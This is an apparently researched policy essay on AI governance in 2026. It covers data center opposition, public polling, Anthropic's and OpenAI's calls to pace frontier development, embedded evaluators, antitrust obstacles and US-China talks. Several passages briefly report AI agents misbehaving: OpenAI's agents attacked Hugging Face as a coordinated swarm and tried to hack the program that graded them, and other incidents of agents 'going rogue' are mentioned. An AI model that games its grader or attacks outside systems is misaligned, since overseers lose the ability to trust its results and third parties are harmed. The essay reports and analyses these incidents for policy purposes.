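Lost white-collar work may be AI's largest present harm, but it is hard to see. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. The gap comes from hiring that never happened, and AI is only a possible cause. A graduate who gets no reply to an application cannot know whether AI was the reason. Kingdon found that statistics can also put a problem on the agenda, but people have to agree on what the numbers mean.

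Data centers are much easier to blame because they stand in a particular town and residents connect them with their electricity bills. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64 percent said it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate", and 77 percent were worried about higher electricity rates. In both Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls, at least 71 percent opposed a data center in their own area, a larger share than opposed a nuclear plant.

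Opponents could also act without waiting for Congress, since local and state governments decide whether to grant many permits. The monitoring group Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

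These responses are local and may only move data centers elsewhere. Trump complained in September that Google wanted to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. If data centers do move, electricity bills in Texas might fall while the danger from the models stayed the same. Nobody designed local limits to support joint governance, but they could contribute to it if many places adopted them together and computing power became scarce.

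AI's effects on jobs and electricity bills came up in the November midterm elections, as did children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses of Congress. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent issue and expects it to top the new Congress's agenda. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the AI policy publication Transformer doubts that AI decided many votes. It finds an effect only in some local races and ballot measures, although the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well.

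Both judgments can be true, because candidates can talk constantly about an issue that changes few votes. The campaign groups' record is weak evidence, since they choose whom to support and a national swing carried many Democrats to victory regardless of that support. Ballot measures on local projects are better evidence because voters answer a question about the project itself, but they reveal little about why the same people chose a senator.

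Politicians' beliefs about the election may affect legislation more than what actually happened. A member of Congress who thinks voters punished a friend of the industry has a reason to support new rules. The change of control also opens what Kingdon called a political window, and several Democrats promised before the vote that they would take up AI in 2027. They will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

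### What polls say about regulation

Large majorities in many countries support rules for AI. The table draws on four polls:

- *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group
- *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG
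- a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI
- *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits too

| Poll | Sample | Position offered | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | About 3,100 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
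| | | Develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules | 9% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | About 48,000 people in 47 countries | AI needs regulation | 70% |
| | | There should be international laws | 76% |
| YouGov | About 2,300 British adults | Developers must prove systems safe before release | 87% |
| | | Ban the development of smarter-than-human AI | 60% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | 64% |

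Gallup's result is the most informative because its question includes a tradeoff. Hardly anyone objects to safety when it doesn't appear to require giving anything up, and the two campaign groups had a reason to want high numbers. None of these questions measures how much people care, so support could be at 80 percent even if almost nobody would change their vote over the issue.

Distrust of the countries that would write international rules also limits support for those rules. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 percent trusted their own government and 53 percent trusted the European Union, but only 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China. An agreement between the two leading AI powers would therefore need some guarantee that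 other countries could rely on without trusting either of them.

### Why it helps to have a technique ready

Critch argues that researchers can make it harder for companies to dismiss a demand as impossible to meet. In a passage quoted in *Andrew Critch on Ai Existential Safety* (2021), he compares a demand whose technical solution is ten years of research away with one whose solution is a year away. Companies can more easily claim that the first is impossible to meet and therefore illegitimate, and they may do so without meaning to mislead anyone. If the solution already exists, denial is harder, though still possible. Critch therefore wants computer scientists to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start working on them early.

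In August 2025, almost a year before the Hugging Face attack, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommended what reports about agents should contain and what records developers should keep for investigators. When the wiki story broke, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, as Gizmodo reported, and promised a framework within weeks. It published the first reports under that framework on September 17, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

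That fits Critch's argument, but it does not show how much the technique itself mattered. Reuters had just embarrassed the company, and European law already required some reports. The recommendations had also been public for a year without producing a common standard, so a ready method was not enough. Having one ready may still have shortened the time between the scandal and the response, which matters if the window for action is brief.

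A company also has to notice an incident before it can report it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing what it described as billions of past agent runs. That review makes it harder for OpenAI and its competitors to argue that finding rare misbehavior in so much data is impractical.

Critch's argument has a limit when the missing technique is a way to control superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said after Coxon's resignation that the company had no concrete plan for controlling such systems. Companies cannot defeat the demand for safety by saying they lack the technique, because the public can answer that they should not build the systems. When a demand has no technical solution, it may turn into a demand for a pause or a ban, as it did with Sanders. Advocates then need a way to check that rivals have stopped.

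### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think warnings like Coxon's produce the wrong demands. Müller and Spielkamp make this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organization that investigates the effects of automated systems. They take long-term risks seriously but object to reasoning that multiplies a small, subjective probability of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future lives, because the product outweighs any present injustice, however uncertain the probability. They also argue that a focus on superintelligence suits AI companies, which can look responsible by funding safety research while avoiding accountability for discrimination, manipulation or environmental damage.

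Müller and Spielkamp's evidence that resources have been diverted is $336 million in AI safety grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and a fellowship that placed a staff member with a senator who helped lead the Senate's work on AI. This shows that AI safety has money and political access, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to addressing present harms.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) extend the criticism to all sides. They compared texts by an institute that warns of extinction, an investor who wants faster development and a research group concerned with present injustice. They argue that warnings of extinction favor centralized control, enthusiasm for acceleration rules out regulation, and some critics of present harms treat reform as futile. Because the study uses only one text from each camp, it can illustrate how such stories narrow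 the options but cannot measure how often they do.

The claim about public attention is easier to test, and Hoes and Gilardi did so in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits, then rated their concern about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

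This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about how legislatures divide their limited time or how funders divide limited grant money. Months of coverage may also affect people differently than a few headlines do.

Congress's agenda in September 2026 gives a small indication of how legislators divide their time. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" covers both kinds of danger, including loss of control as well as serious damage to civil liberties and labor markets. In the week after Coxon's warning, Speaker Johnson planned a House vote on only one AI-related measure, a bill about data centers.

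## Why competing AI companies ask for common rules

In the summer of 2026, while Congress hesitated to regulate AI companies, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if needed. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

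### Four possible motives

The most direct reason to want a common rule is that a company can lose ground by being more careful than its competitors. If it spends an extra six weeks on safety, they have six weeks to catch up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls such a delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. A rule that delays every company by the same six weeks leaves the lead intact.

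Competition can sometimes favor the careful company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei says that when a candidate takes a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice just to seem a good fit. This approach probably works best for practices that attract enough recruits and customers to make up for their drawbacks, which would rule out waiting several months.

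A second motive is to avoid being blamed for a competitor's accident. Customers and legislators can't easily compare safety practices, so an accident at one company lowers trust in all of them. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about American nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this problem. But an accident can also send a company's customers to its competitors. Which effect is stronger depends on whether outsiders can tell the companies apart, so a company with a good safety record might prefer advertising it to asking for common rules.

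Companies may also accept mild rules to avoid harsher ones. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, found that American manufacturers cut toxic emissions faster in states where environmental groups had more members, which made new laws a more credible threat. A company with this motive will try to do less than the law would have required. By September 2026 Senator Sanders was preparing a bill to pause advanced AI, which gave AI companies such a threat to consider.

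Finally, rules can burden smaller rivals more heavily. Suppose every new model needs an outside audit that costs $20 million. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half of revenue for a startup that takes in $40 million. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Critics call this regulatory capture.

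The details a company would fight for help to tell these motives apart.

| Main motive | The company would support | The company would resist |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing to careless rivals | Limits on its own best models, with checks on every competitor | Limits that competitors could evade |
| Shared blame for accidents | Incident reports and inspections that reach the weakest company | Exemptions for companies with poor practices |
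| Fear of harsher law | Mild national standards that replace state laws and shield it from lawsuits | Freedom for states and courts to go further |
| Burdening smaller rivals | Expensive duties for every developer and restrictions on freely available models | Exemptions for small developers |

A company's timing and its willingness to act alone are also useful evidence of why it wants common rules. If it mainly fears harsher law, it should start asking for rules when such a law becomes likely. A company that fears only its rivals should be willing to take at least the cheaper steps alone.

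### What became of earlier promises

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum funds safety research and publishes guidance, but it cannot make a member hold back a model. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a more demanding scheme. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The companies did not adopt the scheme.

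At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks setting thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. But each company set its own thresholds and faced no penalty for breaking its commitments. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing a model without timely safety information. Google denied it, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

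Anthropic itself was asking for little more than disclosure at that time. In June 2026, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why the company had changed its position. In 2023 and 2024, he recalled, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents. He now thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation like that of aircraft. Under his proposal, outside experts would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

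### The events of September 12

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on September 12, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI industry became public. It gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Second, if unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

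Amodei's other reason was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The agents had worked as a group, sacrificed themselves for its success and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. This is a strong form of the shared-blame argument, although Amodei bases it more on technical problems the companies share than on reputation.

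People called for a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now see in today's models how alignment can fail, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

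The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and Amodei describes several possible levels of agreement. Training and technical progress would continue. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

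The replies came within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would give outside evaluators access too. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, points out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers, so Musk was not speaking purely as a competitor. After the essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law on testing and a ban on selling the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China.

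Altman gave more detail on September 14, saying that the industry's older safety frameworks had focused on the release of finished models and neglected what happens during development (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). He said OpenAI now wrote "explicit safety cases" before training runs that it expected to increase capabilities significantly. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. A week later OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States.

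None of these statements set a date or a speed, and two companies in the exchange had strong reasons to keep going. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both been preparing stock market debuts that could break records. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went public in November.

### Part 2 and the 14-day wait

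On November 30 Amodei published the sequel, which contains an outline for legislation and several measures that Anthropic had adopted by itself. The legislation would rest on five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test and audit the models.
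3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning the kind that goes on without human intervention or understanding.
5. The government would pace the frontier by holding back models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit would be a waiting period. Ordinarily, a company can use a new model to develop its successor as soon as training ends. Under the proposal, it would have to use older models for that work for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. This would give people time to study the new model before it influences the next one.

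Anthropic adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. The company also delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved staff to security during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the safety work was not good enough by January.

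The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14 days almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and even that generously assumes no progress during each wait. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now says that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85, whereas Häggström wants Anthropic to stop.

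Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, is less dismissive. His group's model, described in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), predicts that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The forecast assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, so a rule with a looser definition of a new model would achieve less. In the model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

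All these figures are medians of very wide ranges. Still, Häggström and Lifland agree that a 14-day wait gains little time, and no one has offered a calculation showing that it gains much. The wait is mainly useful as practice. A company that has kept a 14-day wait knows how to keep a 60-day one, and evaluators get a chance to learn how to check it. Lifland would go much further and pause AI research while seeking an international agreement. He would also rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than rely on capability thresholds.

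The waiting periods Amodei proposes are also evidence about motives. He recommends 60 to 90 days but is prepared to wait only 14 alone, as a company that fears its rivals would. Häggström objects that anyone who might be about to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Whether stopping alone would help depends on *r*, which here is the danger that Anthropic's own models would add if OpenAI continued the race.

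### Evaluators, the White House Accord and cryptography

The commitment to embedded evaluators has advanced furthest. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR staff employee-like access and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei's original offer included desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

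*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November 2026, describes how OpenAI admitted METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Four assessors are harder to influence than one, but an agreed scope could still keep all four away from an awkward subject, and what they can publish depends partly on what OpenAI treats as confidential.

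METR has already published one important result, its November finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The public could not have measured that from outside. But competitors can also learn from it how much they might gain by automating their own research, so this kind of openness could intensify the race unless it comes with some restraint, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues would predict.

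The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment that executives signed on September 29, extends a weaker form of outside scrutiny to more companies. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, and the value of the audits will depend heavily on what those standards require.

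Anthropic and OpenAI have also handled one dangerous discovery together. Their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking and private messages. In early December The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies replied on December 5 in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the government about them and restricted access to the findings, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

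This was joint governance on a small scale. It was an easy case because neither company would gain by giving criminals a way to break encryption, and the government was already involved.

### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

AI companies that agree on a common pace of development may break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and American courts treat a plain agreement among competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. They judge most other agreements by their effects on competition. If four companies agreed to delay their next models, a court could see the delay as a limit on output, since customers would wait longer for better products.

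A good purpose may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Courts also have reason to be suspicious of rivals who slow technology down together. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the major carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution, and the companies settled the case without a trial.

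The September statements led to a lawsuit almost at once. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need a waiver. The plaintiffs may struggle because *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) requires a complaint to contain facts that make an actual agreement plausible, and similar behavior by competitors is not enough. But even a weak lawsuit can lead lawyers to stop researchers at competing companies from meeting.

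Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety without legal risk. Governments would not have to take part in the talks. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff had introduced a bipartisan bill in July with a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. That exemption would not obviously cover an agreement about pace. An American waiver also would not protect the companies in Europe. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only comparable protection for standards agreed between competitors concerns sustainability.

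Critics doubt the companies' motives in asking for common rules, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A broad antitrust exemption could let the largest companies divide up the market in the name of safety, which is a good reason to limit any exemption to stated subjects and let the government see the discussions.

Altman thinks safety work can begin without an antitrust exemption or a new law, and he is right about many measures. A company may decide on its own to write safety cases, admit evaluators or delay a model, and competitors may copy it. Companies may also lobby together for legislation, which the Supreme Court protected in *Noerr* (1961). A private bargain in which each company slows down because the others have promised to is still legally risky, but rivals in an assurance game need something like that promise. A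 law that imposes the same wait on everyone would avoid the problem, so companies that sincerely want to slow down have a legal as well as a commercial reason to ask the government for rules.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser, has made the charge of self-interest most persistently. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he objected the following July to treating Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify, as tainted by stolen intellectual property. American startups build on these models, and Sacks said Anthropic wanted to avoid the competition. Chamath Palihapitiya, another venture capitalist, similarly read the September essay as a case for stopping open models and concentrating power in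 Anthropic.

After that essay, Sacks told the companies to slow down if they were worried and to stop asking for anything in return. According to Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks wants AI companies to be kept in check by product liability, the duty to pay for harm that a product causes, rather than by a system of government approval.

Anthropic's proposals offer some evidence against the charge. The June plan would test only models above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most startups. California's 2025 transparency law, which Anthropic supported, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and says that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted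 to avoid harsher rules would have asked for a federal law that states could not exceed and that shielded it from lawsuits. Anthropic's request for binding tests also does not appear to have been made in panic, since it came in June, before the public had heard of the Hugging Face attack.

The charge is harder to dismiss for open models. A company that sells access to its model can withdraw that access after a failed test, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Rules that require a developer to reverse a release would be much harder on open developers, even if they had a sound safety purpose. A startup also loses the protection of a threshold once it grows large enough to challenge the leaders. And limits on chip sales to China would weaken some of Anthropic's strongest competitors, whatever else they achieved. Sacks and Palihapitiya also have interests at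 stake, since investors in startups benefit from free models.

Liability is a less complete answer than Sacks suggests. It gives a company a reason to prevent harm it could afford to pay for, but a court cannot collect more than the company owns, and it could collect nothing after human extinction. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability for roughly this reason. Mowshowitz agrees, though he considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate".

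Fear of losing to rivals explains the proposals better than regulatory capture does, at least in Anthropic's case. There is less evidence about OpenAI. Altman has welcomed a federal framework with "consistent" requirements, which could mean either a strong national minimum or a law that stops states from going further.

### Which commitments cost something

A company gives up almost nothing by agreeing with an essay. Anthropic and OpenAI probably give up little more under the White House Accord, because both had already admitted outside assessors when the White House announced the December deadline. A company that has had less outside scrutiny may have to give up more. Making a safety case also requires little sacrifice, unless it leads a company to cancel or postpone a training run.

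Embedded evaluators continually take up staff time and learn secrets, and they may publish something that alarms customers or regulators. Anthropic could end the arrangement, but doing so after praising it so publicly would be embarrassing.

The 14-day wait slows Anthropic a little. The company can still sell the new model and use it for safety work during those two weeks, and it decides which models advance the frontier. The pretraining delay looks more serious, because it lasts at least six weeks and leads in this race last a few months. But outsiders can't tell how firm the November date was, and some of the security work would have been worth doing anyway. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though many things can move a share price in one morning.

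If safety was really why OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026, the company may have put off receiving a large amount of money for it. In August, OpenAI had promised to slow the development of Astra over cybersecurity concerns, but it lost little ground, since a version of Astra ranked first among the new models by late November. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models and put off the full internal use of one. Anthropic's pause comes closest to a real sacrifice, because customers can switch to a competitor while they wait. How much Anthropic gives up depends on how long it keeps waiting once they begin to leave.

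## How governments have begun to negotiate

In a September essay, Amodei asked democratic governments to seek agreements on AI with authoritarian ones. The United States and China were already preparing to discuss AI, and other governments had spent three years trying to build a broader arrangement. Talks between the United States and China involve the countries whose companies build nearly all of the most capable models, but exclude all others. Universal bodies such as the United Nations (UN) include every country, but anything they adopt has to suit close to 200 governments. Smaller coalitions can move faster because reluctant governments stay away, though those may be the governments whose participation matters most.

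### From New York to Shenzhen

Before 2026, American and Chinese officials had held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. It produced no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Fudan University (2026), Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 made AI a more practical part of talks between the two countries.

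On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade negotiations, met in New York. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) reports that this round lasted eight hours. According to ifeng's *中美经贸磋商新增AI议题* (2026), the American side proposed that the governments notify each other of AI safety problems. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, thought this was technically feasible and could become the first arrangement between the two countries really aimed at managing an AI crisis. He advised them to first agree on which events it would cover and who would contact whom. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip export controls were not on the agenda.

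Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. This setting has advantages because trade negotiators meet often and have their leaders' attention. But they are not experts on AI or military crises, and discussing AI alongside tariffs can lead governments to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other.

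After Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would meet again by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They did not agree to slow down, and ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders had rebuffed the AI industry's recent calls to do so.

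Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Pacific economies. It was their third meeting of the year, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to limit the military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

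### Two accounts of the same talks

The governments have described these steps differently. The table compares American officials' statements with China's accounts, taken from two Xinhua articles: *Urgent* (2026) on the September agreement and *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) on the Shenzhen meeting.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
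|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Topics for November | Testing advanced models before release; keeping human judgment in command | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Incident channel | A direct way to warn each other of serious incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Outcome in Shenzhen | No major military operation without a human involved | AI should always remain under human control; no mention of armed forces |

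The disagreement over the name is harmless in itself, but it gives a small indication of how closely the two sides' announcements match. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". In the Chinese report of the Shenzhen meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Trump hopes to cooperate on "super intelligence", farm products and energy, while Xi uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. Beijing seems to treat the new name as Trump's own.

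The difference over military AI matters more. Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to stay under human control, but he had said nearly the same thing in Washington in September, so China's account contains no new commitment. That account omits the understanding Bessent described but does not deny it, and Chinese officials may have accepted it in private. So far, the only detailed evidence for it comes from the US side. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work.

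Bessent's wording is also loose. He spoke of "any" military decisions and then of "major" actions, and most uses of AI in war involve decisions smaller than a major action. If a program picks out targets during a battle that people have already started, the first phrase might require human involvement while the second might not. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies the evidence for an hour or approves a recommendation in seconds.

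An incident from the spring of 2026 shows that human involvement can guarantee little. According to Huxiu, CNN reported on September 18 that an American intelligence analyst had used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship, and the operation stopped only when a senior analyst reread the report and found it unsound. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson claimed not to know of the case.

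People took part in every stage of that operation, so it would have met the standard Bessent described even if they had boarded the ship. They did not board it because someone had the time, knowledge and authority to reject the machine's answer. A more demanding agreement would have to require those conditions, which are hard for a foreign government to check.

The understanding probably requires little of the United States. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, already required that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over autonomous weapons. By Downs and colleagues' measure, a promise to continue existing practice has almost no depth. It could gain some depth if it kept either country from dropping that practice later, when faster automated weapons might make human judgment seem like a disadvantage.

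### Whether the November dialogue took place

Xinhua announced in September that the "next round" of the dialogue would take place in November, so the New York talks apparently counted as the first. On November 10, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue.

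Trump and Xi discussed AI, but there is no public evidence that the planned dialogue met. Bessent went to Shenzhen, and Yang and Wang list He Lifeng among the officials who attended the leaders' meeting. Neither China's account of the meeting nor Bessent's remarks afterward mentioned a session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or progress on the channel. The officials may have talked privately, or the governments may have let the leaders' conversation replace the second round.

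The two sides did agree to write an action plan for their overall relationship. The leaders expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December, giving officials another chance to hold the dialogue or at least explain what happened to it.

### What would happen after an alert

The incident channel is the most practical part of the September agreement, but almost nothing about how it would work is settled. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement explained who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after receiving a warning. Huxiu adds that China had not named an office to answer the line, and that the two sides had not agreed on who decides whether something seriously threatens national security. Beijing insists on reciprocity and does not want Washington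 to define the threshold alone.

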